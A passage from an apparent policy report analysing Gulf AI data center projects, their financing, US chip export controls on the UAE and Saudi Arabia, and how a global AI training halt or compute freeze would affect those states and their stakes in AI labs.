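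The state is lending to Humain as well. On November 8 the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra, signed two loans worth up to $667 million, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported the next day. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips that will draw about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW, forty times as much power as the chips will draw. Building the grid first would limit the damage from a halt, because a substation can supply a factory or a desalination plant if the data center is never built.

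Humain is seeking outside money for the rest, starting with $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for the 250 MW mentioned above. It would build this capacity with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company, and might expand it to 1 GW. The money would be a mix of debt and shares, and the market regulator's approval would take two to three months, according to InternetUA's *Компанія із Саудівської Аравії залучить понад $2 млрд на розбудову інфраструктури ШІ* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Humain is also preparing to sell shares on the stock market, but in September it had not set a date or size. In *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, Hancock (2026) warned that Humain might struggle to put its projects in the right order and to secure customers.

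These sums would cover only a small part of the plan. At $30 billion per gigawatt, including chips, 3 GW would cost $90 billion and 6 GW would cost $180 billion. Aramco's cash, the Infra loans and the $2.5 billion fund total less than $6 billion, enough for about 190 MW. PIF can add more, and some customers may bring their own chips. Even so, an estimate of Saudi Arabia's possible loss from a halt that used the full price of 6 GW would include money that nobody has yet raised.

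### How far the projects have got

The table sorts the main projects by status. The Saudi rows overlap, so they cannot be added up. The same building might hold AMD chips, use the new grid connection and count toward the 3 GW.

| Project | Capacity | Status | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's existing data centers | Unclear | Running | December 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 MW | Built, in testing | December 2026 |
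| Khazna's Ajman site | 100 MW | Close to delivery | December 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, the rest | 800 MW | Announced, crews mobilizing for the next phase | December 2026 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, the rest | 4 GW | Announced, under redesign | September 2026 |
| Humain, chips on loan from Infra | About 25 MW | Loan contract signed | November 2026 |
| Humain, grid connections | Up to 1 GW | Loan contract signed | November 2026 |
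| Humain and Cohere | Unclear | Agreed | July 2026 |
| Amazon's Saudi AI zone | Up to 50 MW | Announced for 2028 | September 2026 |
| Humain and Al Moammar | 250 MW, perhaps 1 GW | Announced, raising money | September 2026 |
| Humain, AMD and Nvidia equipment | Up to 1 GW | Announced | May 2025 |
| Humain's overall target | 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW in all | Announced | September and November 2026 |

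At the 5 GW campus that includes Stargate UAE, 200 MW (4%) is ready or nearly ready. In May 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast more than 6 GW of working data centers in the Middle East by 2030. Meeting that forecast now requires very fast building. *Saudi data centre executives prioritise AI capacity amid rising demand* (Diaaeddine, 2026) reports a survey in which 85% of Saudi and Emirati data center executives named construction delays as a concern in their capital spending, compared with 66% worldwide.

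### Who pays whom

In Abu Dhabi, G42 and its lenders put up money long before tenants pay any rent. Khazna, which is backed by G42, MGX and the American investment firm Silver Lake, has borrowed $2.62 billion from two Emirati banks, according to EnterpriseAM's *Khazna Data Centers lines up USD 2.62 bn in debt*. The ten-year loan pays for several sites in the UAE and abroad. Khazna has to repay it whether or not its tenants stay, so its owners would take the first losses, and the banks would lose money only if those owners let Khazna fail.

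Who owns the chips matters more, because they make up about two thirds of the cost on the rough figures above. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns those at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. But under the US-UAE deal of May 2025, four fifths of the chips were meant for American companies, so Oracle could own some or all of those at Stargate UAE. If it does, G42 is a landlord for those chips, providing a building, power and cooling. Owning the chips and selling computing would earn G42 far more in a good year and lose it far more in a bad one.

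OpenAI's rent in Abu Dhabi is not public, but an American deal allows a rough estimate. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to rent 4.5 GW of capacity from Oracle for about $30 billion a year, according to w.media's *OpenAI to rent 4.5 GW of data center power from Oracle* (2025). That is $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt. At the same price, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi would bring in about $1.3 billion a year, and the full gigawatt would earn back its $30 billion cost in four and a half years, before electricity, staff and interest. This comparison works only if the rent includes the chips, since rent for the building alone would be much lower.

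In Saudi Arabia, nearly all the visible money comes from the state. PIF and Aramco own Humain, and Infra lends to it, so collecting on the loans would only shift a loss from one state body to another. The proposed $2.5 billion fund would be the first sizable transfer of risk to outsiders in this group of deals, though some of its investors would also be Saudi.

### What the contracts might say

Neither G42 nor OpenAI has published the contract for Stargate UAE, so its length, price and exit conditions are secret. The terms of Humain's deals with Amazon, Cohere and xAI are secret too. What happens to the rent after a halt would depend mostly on two kinds of clause.

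The first is a minimum payment, often called "take or pay", which requires a tenant to pay for the capacity it has reserved even if it leaves the chips idle. If OpenAI had reserved the first 200 MW for five years at the American price, it would owe $6.7 billion in total whatever governments did about training. Without a minimum payment it could owe nothing, and G42 would have to find another tenant just when other labs were also cutting back. Even with a strict clause, a halt might hurt the tenant's finances so much that it couldn't pay.

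The second is a change-of-law clause, which allocates the cost when a new law makes a contract more expensive or partly illegal. The clause could let the tenant pay less, let it leave, or hold it to the original terms. Its effect under a training cap would depend heavily on the wording. A clause that applies when the law forbids "use of the site" would not help the tenant, because inference would still be legal. The tenant might get relief if the clause covered a ban on its "intended use" and the contract named training as that use.

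If a contract has no such clause, the general law of contract decides. Many large commercial contracts in the Gulf are governed by English law, though nobody outside the companies can check whether these ones are. Under English law, a contract ends when a later event makes it illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed, but not when the event only makes it a bad deal for one side. So a tenant that could still run its chatbot on the chips would probably have to keep paying rent after a training cap. But if a compute freeze made it illegal for Khazna to put up the next eight buildings, OpenAI would probably owe no rent on them, and Abu Dhabi would bear the loss on whatever it had already spent on land, design and equipment.

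G42 had bought all the equipment with long delivery times for the first 200 MW by October 2025, according to its press release (G42, 2025). The two buildings were still under construction. If G42 does the same for the next phase, it will be committed to large orders many months before it has anything to rent out. It would therefore be most exposed to a compute freeze early in each phase, when it has bought equipment for buildings it may not be allowed to finish.

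### The Iranian strikes and the redesign

The Gulf's data center plans have already suffered a severe shock from war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. AWS was still reporting disrupted service in the region six months later. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain, after Iran said it had aimed missiles at them.

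Iran also threatened Stargate UAE by name. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The map was apparently accurate, since two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

By September the UAE was revising the plan. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report citing six people familiar with the matter, describes a likely change from a single 10-square-mile campus to a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and some underground buildings. The most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains in the north and northeast.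 The first phase was to continue where it was, with some added protection.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review" to meet the security standards for infrastructure of this size. This does not rule out a redesign, since a company can build its first phase on schedule while it redesigns the other four fifths. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to a decision or how it would affect costs and dates. The account of the redesign rests on anonymous sources, though they include an American official and a Western diplomat as well as industry executives.

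The state-backed companies have kept building throughout. Khazna protected its workers at the height of the war and finished the two buildings by December. It told Bloomberg it had seen no slowdown in customers' demand or confidence, though a developer has an interest in saying so. Foreign investors are more divided. Jacopo Picilli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data center operators in the region, said some were going ahead almost as before while others preferred to wait.

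Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, thinks the main danger is a lack of committed tenants. He told Bloomberg that Gulf funds can pay for buildings and electricity, but that without long commitments from the big Western cloud companies, the projects may end up as high-tech buildings without servers. A training halt could also leave them empty, because they depend on those tenants. The governments have shown that they will keep spending even under attack. Whether OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon would keep renting after a halt depends on their contracts and on how much inference they have to run.

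The redesign would also change the effect of a training halt, because several smaller sites would suit inference better than the largest training runs. But a 100 MW data center could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks, by the rough figures used earlier for a 1 GW site. Inspectors enforcing a cap would therefore have to watch every such site, including any inside a mountain or under military control, and the UAE might be reluctant to let them in.

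Missile strikes make the Gulf riskier than Texas or Norway, so a nervous tenant can move its work to either place, and the UAE has to spend more on concrete and interceptors to win it back. A global halt on training would apply in Texas and Norway too, so a tenant would gain nothing by moving its training, and it could still run inference in Abu Dhabi as before. Another year of strikes could easily be worse for the finished buildings than a training cap. A compute freeze would be worse than either for the 4.8 GW that Khazna has yet to build, because no redesign could get around it.

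## Chips: what the Gulf buys and how far Washington controls it

The AI chips going into the large Gulf data centers are American designs, mostly Nvidia's, and Washington controls who may buy them under US export law. It could therefore impose much of a compute freeze on the Gulf by withholding new chips, but it has far less power over chips already running there. In July 2026 it gave up some of its control by exempting the UAE's government and main AI company from licensing, though it gave Saudi Arabia no such exemption.

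### How a chip gets to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. American export law covers them anyway, because it applies to products made with American technology as well as to goods leaving American ports. The agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. A shipment to the Gulf goes through five steps:

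1. **Rule.** The exporter looks up the chip on the BIS control list, which covers the chips that labs use for frontier training. On paper these need a license for every country in the world. In practice BIS enforces the requirement only for certain groups of countries, and for companies based in China or other places under a US arms embargo, wherever they operate.
2. **Permit.** Unless the buyer is exempt, the exporter applies for a license. BIS can refuse it, limit the number of chips or attach conditions.
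3. **Buyer.** The exporter checks the company receiving the chips, and everyone who will use them, against US sanctions and blacklists. Exempt buyers have to pass these checks too, as the law firm Skadden notes in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026).
4. **Installation.** The owner installs the chips under any security terms in the license or the agreement between the governments, such as checks on customers who log in from abroad.
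5. **Later checks.** BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities. An owner also needs permission to pass the chips on, even to another company in the same country, unless the new owner is exempt.

Whether a buyer needs a license can depend on its nationality as well as its location. According to Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that a Chinese company's office in Dubai needs a license for chips it would use there.

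### From caps to a deal

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the license requirement to the Gulf and other regions, because officials feared that Chinese companies would get the chips there. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers, put the UAE in the middle one, and capped its chip purchases. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

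The same week, Trump announced a technology agreement with the UAE in Abu Dhabi. A preliminary version let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to *American National Security For Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats that is very critical of the deal. Humain's latest Nvidia plan allows about 3 kilowatts of capacity per chip. At that rate, each year's 500,000 chips would need about 1.6 GW, and the imports would fill the whole 5 GW campus in a little over three years.

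In return, the UAE promised to match its spending at home with investment in American AI infrastructure, a promise it repeated in July 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States overall. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced strict measures against diversion, joint checks on customers, and a rule reserving the campus's computing for American cloud companies and other approved providers. These terms control who uses the chips, but the announcement doesn't limit what an approved user may train on them.

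G42 had begun cutting its ties with China before the agreement. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested in G42 and gained a board seat and the right to audit how it used American technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Whether G42 fully cut its Chinese ties is disputed. Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, and that US intelligence had caught G42 supplying technology that China used to improve missiles. Jacob Helberg, a State Department undersecretary, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough checks, G42 had cut those ties.

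The Commerce Department did not approve the first chips until November 2025, when it let G42 buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. At 3 kilowatts each, they would draw about 110 MW, just over half the capacity of the first two buildings at Stargate UAE. By February 2026 G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system to American specifications. Helberg said the system would let US officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules.

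### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS then dropped the license requirement for the most important buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) removes the UAE from two restricted country groups, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons and D:4 for missile technology. It moves the UAE to A:5, the group with the most favorable treatment, alongside India, South Korea and many European countries. Approved buyers in the UAE can now also get many military goods, satellites and civil nuclear items without a license.

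Under the UAE's new status, only buyers listed by BIS are exempt from the chip license. D:4 is one of the few country groups for which BIS requires that license, so leaving it would otherwise have let nearly every company in the UAE buy chips freely. BIS added a clause that keeps the requirement in place for the rest of the country's buyers.

| Buyer in the UAE | License for advanced chips? | Terms |
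|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No | No end date; state-owned companies do not qualify |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | Ends April 6, 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No | No end date; covers their subsidiaries |
| MGX | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies | Yes | May apply for exemption, with a decision due in 30 days |
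| Companies with a Chinese parent | Yes | Applies even if they operate only in the UAE |

The rule does not limit training or the number of chips an exempt buyer may import. The Secretary of Commerce decides on new exemptions after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The departments of Defense and Energy, which help review ordinary license applications, have no formal role in these decisions.

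BIS gave military and commercial reasons for the rule. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and BIS credited it there with "a key role advancing U.S. interests during Operation Epic Fury", the American name for the 2026 war on Iran. BIS also cited trade, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and better Emirati export controls. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had gone directly to the White House after the war began and pointed to the trade benefits India gained when it became a major defense partner.

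If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by April 2027, the rule requires them to apply again to keep their exemption. The Jerusalem Post reports that UAE officials have indicated that G42 plans to become an American company owned mainly by American investors. Bloomberg later reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering a new entity in the United States. They had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment.

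A sale to American owners would secure less for G42 than TNW suggests when it argues that American ownership is the only arrangement G42 would not have to keep renewing. BIS issued the July rule without public consultation and put it into force the day it announced it, and it could remove any company from the list just as quickly. If Congress capped training by US companies abroad, an American G42 would also have to obey that cap in Abu Dhabi.

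### Saudi Arabia still needs licenses

Saudi Arabia was in group D:4 along with the UAE, and the July rule left it there, so Humain still depends on licenses. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 chips for Humain in November 2025, after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House. The department approved the same number for G42, and both approvals came with security and reporting requirements.

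On the day of the approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the license covered about 6% of the plan. Elon Musk also announced a 500 MW data center with Humain that would run on Nvidia chips. At 3 kilowatts per chip, that site alone would use about 160,000. xAI's exemption would not cover them, because it applies only in the UAE.

In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a smaller next step of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, starting that quarter, with large deployments from mid-2027. Of that capacity, 50 MW is for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The 2025 approval might cover these chips if Humain has not used it up and it includes the models Humain is now ordering.

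Saudi Arabia has also kept closer ties with Chinese technology companies than the UAE has, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Those ties became riskier in November 2026. BIS issued a rule to stop Chinese customers from using restricted chips remotely through data centers in other countries. It also extended the chip license requirement to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). MiniMax, the Chinese company behind humain-m3, could probably not train Humain's next model on American chips in Riyadh without US permission.

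### What Washington could stop or demand

A compute freeze would be the easiest kind of halt for Washington to enforce in the Gulf. BIS could stop approving licenses for Humain, and it could either take G42 off the exempt list or let the exemption expire in April 2027.

BIS can also blacklist a single company, which then needs a license for almost any American technology. According to Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026), the United States was preparing in late November 2026 to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore chip firm whose controlling shareholder is alleged to be a Chinese spy. Blacklisting G42 would be an extreme step against a company chaired by the UAE president's brother, and it would restrict far more than G42's next chip shipment.

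A training cap is harder to enforce through export controls, because compliance depends on what the owner does with the chips after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security could make the cap a license condition. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) already does something similar for China, allowing some chip sales subject to limits on volume and checks on customers and remote access. A Gulf license could likewise forbid training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and require the owner to keep logs for inspectors.

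Such a condition would work better in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, where exempt buyers have no license to attach it to. BIS would have to change the exemption before it could impose the condition on them. The exemption would matter little for OpenAI or Microsoft, because Congress could regulate them directly. But G42, as long as it stays Emirati, and the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, might escape the condition.

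### Chips already installed

Once a data center has its chips, it needs no further American permission to run them. Nvidia has said its chips contain no kill switch, so as far as is publicly known, Washington could not turn them off remotely.

Even the first approvals would leave the Gulf with enough computing to break a cap. A GB300 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40% of that speed, as assumed earlier, 35,000 of them would deliver 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. If the UAE received the full 500,000 chips a year, one year's deliveries could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in two to three days. Stopping exports would limit how much computing the Gulf could add, but could not by itself enforce a training cap there.

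Washington would still have some influence over the installed chips. American companies will operate many of them and would have to obey American law. Large clusters also need spare parts and software updates. The owner could not legally sell the chips to a buyer that needs a license and lacks one. The stated purpose of G42's monitoring system is to show who has access to the clusters. It might also reveal a forbidden run, but only with information on which chips work together and for how long.

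Congress may also require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, through the Chip Security Act, one of several bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defense bill. This would help against smuggling and show inspectors where to look, but a chip at its declared location could still be used in a forbidden training run.

The threat to withhold new chips is weak over a few months, because a Gulf owner could finish a large training run before the loss of supplies did much harm. It grows stronger over several years as the installed chips fall behind newer ones and lose much of their value.

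### Would Chinese chips offer a way out?

A global halt would have to include China, so Gulf states could not legally get around it by buying Chinese chips. Those chips would matter more if the halt were only American or Western, or if an agreement broke down.

Chinese chips could replace American ones for the Gulf's own models. Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI chip from 2025, can do roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30% of that speed, 10,000 of them could repeat the training of K2-V2, the largest Gulf-made model with published figures, in about 25 days. Chinese chips tend to use more electricity for the same work, but the Gulf has more spare power than most places. Switching would still mean rewriting software built for Nvidia's chips and probably accepting more failures.

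Chinese chips would not suit the gigawatt campuses, whose main tenants are American. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US export law, and OpenAI is not going to move into a data center full of them. China is also short of good chips, or its companies would have little reason to go to such lengths to get access to American ones through Singapore and Malaysia. TNW reports that Beijing has also been considering export controls on its own chips and models.

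Abu Dhabi would also put its American supply at risk by buying Chinese chips. G42 removed Huawei's equipment to win Microsoft's investment, and if it went back to Huawei, BIS would have an obvious reason to end its exemption. Riyadh has not committed as strongly to either side. A modest cluster of Chinese chips for Arabic models might be a realistic backup for Saudi Arabia, but it could not fill 3 GW of data centers meant for American customers.

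### Does dependence make compliance likely?

The record so far suggests that Abu Dhabi will make large concessions to keep getting American chips. G42 has given up Chinese equipment, agreed to American monitoring, and discussed selling control of itself. A secret training run would risk the access those concessions helped secure for the sake of one model. Mohammed Soliman, the analyst cited earlier, told Hancock that Nvidia's deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments, so Huang's departure would not change their direction. Breaking a halt would therefore damage relations with the US government as well as with Nvidia. The UAE also relies on the US for military protection in a region where Iran has been firing missiles at data centers.

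Critics of the July rule argue that Washington has been giving this power away. Each shipment adds to the stock of chips that Washington cannot take back, and exempt buyers no longer need its approval to import more. If a halt looked likely, G42 could order as many chips as Nvidia would sell it before the rules changed. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, doubts that the UAE has shown it can keep a data center secure, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, one of the two Emirati firms that the rule exempts, says the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

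Washington might also be unwilling to use the power it has. It wants Emirati investment and military help, and Nvidia wants the sales. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee also suggest a more personal motive for Trump. Shortly before his inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, and the Democrats call the chip approvals that followed a possible "pay to play" scheme. The White House denies any conflict of interest. If the Emiratis doubt that Washington would stop the chips, threatening to do so gives it less leverage.

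Support in Washington for tighter chip controls grew in November 2026, and members of both parties are pushing for them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honor its Gulf contracts but monitor more closely how customers use the chips.

Washington's control over chip supply is probably still strong enough to hold the UAE and Saudi Arabia to a halt that the United States supports, particularly one that lasts for years. But if most of the world agreed to stop training and the United States refused, dependence on American chips would give both Gulf states a strong reason to keep training too.

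## Gulf funds' shares in AI companies and in data centers abroad

A training halt would also affect Gulf investments outside the region. Gulf state funds own shares in American labs that would have to stop or shrink their training, and they are helping to pay for data centers in the United States and France. Share prices can fall within minutes of an announcement, so these holdings would probably lose value long before a data center tenant in Abu Dhabi stopped paying rent.

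### Stakes in the labs

MGX has bought into Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The funds rarely publish what they paid, but the size of each funding round and the company's valuation are usually public. In the table, "announced" means the fund or the company has confirmed the purchase.

| Investor | Company | Date | Deal | Company's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | Co-led a $30 billion round | $380 billion | Announced |
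| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | Joined a $65 billion round | $965 billion | Announced |
| MGX | Anthropic | November 2026 | Bought more at the stock market listing | $1.5 trillion | Reported |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | February 2026 | Joined the $30 billion round | $380 billion | Reported |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | Co-led a $122 billion round | $852 billion | Announced |
| MGX and other Emirati investors | OpenAI | November 2026 | Several billion dollars in a new round | $1.25 trillion | Reported |
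| MGX | xAI, now part of SpaceX | January 2026 | Joined a $20 billion round | About $230 billion | Purchase announced, value reported |
| Humain | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Early 2026 | $3 billion in the same round | About $230 billion | Purchase announced, value reported |

MGX's profit on Anthropic is the best evidence of the size of any stake. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). The shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50 (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), then closed at $97.17. At that price, MGX had an unrealized gain (profit on shares it still holds) of about $20 billion, an MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese) reports that MGX already owned some Anthropic shares before the February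 round.

A dollar invested in February had become about four dollars by the close on November 19, after allowing for new shares issued in between. If MGX had bought its whole stake in February, it would have paid about $6.5 billion for shares worth about $26.5 billion that day. It bought some shares earlier and some later, so the true value could be several billion dollars higher or lower.

Qatar's stake is harder to estimate. Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the Qatar Investment Authority among the February investors, and Fortune (2026) counted sovereign wealth funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi among Anthropic's backers in June. Any shares Qatar bought in February and kept would also have roughly quadrupled in value.

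The main Saudi stake in an AI company is now a holding in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Humain announced in February 2026 that it had invested $3 billion in xAI just before SpaceX took xAI over, and that its holding had become SpaceX shares. The Qatar Investment Authority had also invested in xAI, according to Finance Middle East's *Gulf sovereign funds expand AI investments with $100 billion push*. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion, at a target valuation that The National (2026) put at $1.75 trillion to $2 trillion. A training halt would hurt SpaceX shares less than shares in a company that only makes AI, because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. But it also leases out computing capacity, and that business depends on demand from AI labs.

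None of these stakes gives a Gulf fund much influence over whether a lab slows down. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can appoint most of the board. The directors must also weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. MGX could not outvote the founders if Anthropic chose to stop training. The chief executive of MGX's most profitable known AI holding called for the slowdown in September.

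### The new OpenAI round

OpenAI has been asking Gulf funds for more money. In October it was in talks with MGX and other Emirati funds for up to $10 billion of a $30 billion round, according to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI sought a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, a price it had set itself instead of negotiating with a lead investor.

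On November 2 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi, including one on using AI in Mubadala's investment work, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later OpenAI's funding round had shrunk to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方*, a Chinese news brief. The brief reports that an Emirati group that includes MGX was expected to be the largest investor, with several billion dollars.

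Investors sent OpenAI the first $11 billion that day, and up to $9 billion more was to follow, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). The sources did not name the investors, so the Emirati share is unconfirmed. The lower valuation is more simply explained by an early October report that OpenAI's revenue was well below what people had believed, so it is not good evidence that investors fear a halt.

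A halt would put this new money at more risk than MGX's older Anthropic shares. The shares MGX bought in February could lose three quarters of their value and still be worth what it paid, while an investor who bought OpenAI shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation would lose money on any fall in price.

### Data centers abroad

Gulf funds' largest foreign projects are in the United States. MGX is a partner in the American Stargate project, which plans to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure by 2029, but MGX has not published its share. It also runs a $30 billion infrastructure partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia. MGX and its partners have bought Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, for about $40 billion, and Varghese reports that they have committed another $5 billion to expand it.

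Kuwait's newest venture is Helix Digital Infrastructure, which the Kuwait Investment Authority launched in June 2026 with Nvidia, the investment firm KKR and the American power producer Vistra, according to The Middle East Observer's *Kuwait Joins Global Race to Finance AI Infrastructure* (2026). Adam Selipsky, who used to run Amazon Web Services, leads it. Helix's backers have together committed more than $10 billion, though they may not have paid all of it yet. If a compute freeze came before Helix had spent much of that money, Kuwait would lose a business opportunity but keep most of the money it had promised.

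In France, MGX plans up to 3 GW of capacity with the state investment bank Bpifrance and the AI company Mistral, which will get priority access. More such deals may follow. The chair of EQT, a large European investment firm, wants to do AI and data center deals jointly with Saudi and Emirati state investors (Khan, 2026, *EQT seeks joint AI and data centre deals*).

Investing in data centers abroad protects the funds from some risks at home, such as Iranian missiles. It gives them little protection against a global halt, and it exposes them somewhat to the host countries' rules. For example, Senator Slotkin has called for a pause on data center construction in the United States, which could stop Aligned's expansion.

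### How a halt reaches a share price

A lab is worth what its current models will earn, plus what investors expect its future models to earn, minus the cost of training those future models. A halt would change all three amounts, and some of the changes would raise the lab's value.

Investors are paying mostly for growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). At its closing price on the first day of trading, the company was worth about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. In June, when the ratio was about 22, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* called it a premium that assumed very fast growth would continue.

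Some of that growth could come without new models, because many businesses have barely started using the ones that exist. But new models also bring in customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after it launched a new model in June.

A global halt would also keep current models competitive for longer. A model normally loses customers when a rival releases a better one, and under a global cap no rival could train a much larger one. The leading labs would still face price competition as others caught up. Analyst Dan Ives argued in September that Meta and other developers would use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to close the gap.

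A halt might reduce the labs' spending on training only slowly. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), Anthropic has about $441 billion of commitments, which is more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI reportedly has more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, about 13 years of its revenue. The labs need much of this computing for inference, but if they could not cancel the rest, they would pay for training capacity they could not legally use.

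### An example with invented numbers

Take an imaginary lab worth $1,000 billion. Its present models earn $40 billion a year before training costs, and this profit shrinks by 40% a year as rivals release better models. Investors discount future money by 10% a year. The value of a steadily shrinking profit is roughly the yearly profit divided by the sum of these two rates:

- **Present models:** 40 / (0.10 + 0.40) = $80 billion.
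- **Future models:** $1,200 billion of expected earnings, minus $280 billion of training costs, leaves $920 billion. Both amounts are in today's money.

Now suppose governments agree on a permanent global training cap. The profit from present models shrinks by only 10% a year, so those models are worth 40 / (0.10 + 0.10) = $200 billion. Investors still expect $300 billion, a quarter of the earlier $1,200 billion, from better methods and new products that fit under the cap. Training costs fall to $60 billion, so future models are worth 300 − 60 = $240 billion.

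A single 90-day wait has a much smaller effect. The net earnings from future models arrive a quarter late, which reduces their value from $920 billion to $898 billion (920 / 1.10^0.25). Current models earn their full profit for an extra quarter, which adds about $8 billion.

| Value in billions of dollars | No halt | Training cap | One 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present models | 80 | 200 | 88 |
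| Future models, after training costs | 920 | 240 | 898 |
| Whole lab | 1,000 | 440 | 986 |
| Change | | −56% | −1% |

The lab's loss under the cap depends heavily on how much investors would still expect future models to earn. If they expected a quarter of what they had before, the lab would lose 56% of its value. The loss would be 26% if they expected half, and 74% if they expected a tenth. If the lab also had to pay for $100 billion of computing it no longer wanted, the 56% loss would become 66%.

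The result for the wait is more robust, as long as the wait happens once and applies to every lab. Eight waits would together delay later models by two years, and even if that delay applied to all future earnings, the lab would lose about 16%. If only one lab had to wait, it could lose much more, because its rivals would take its customers.

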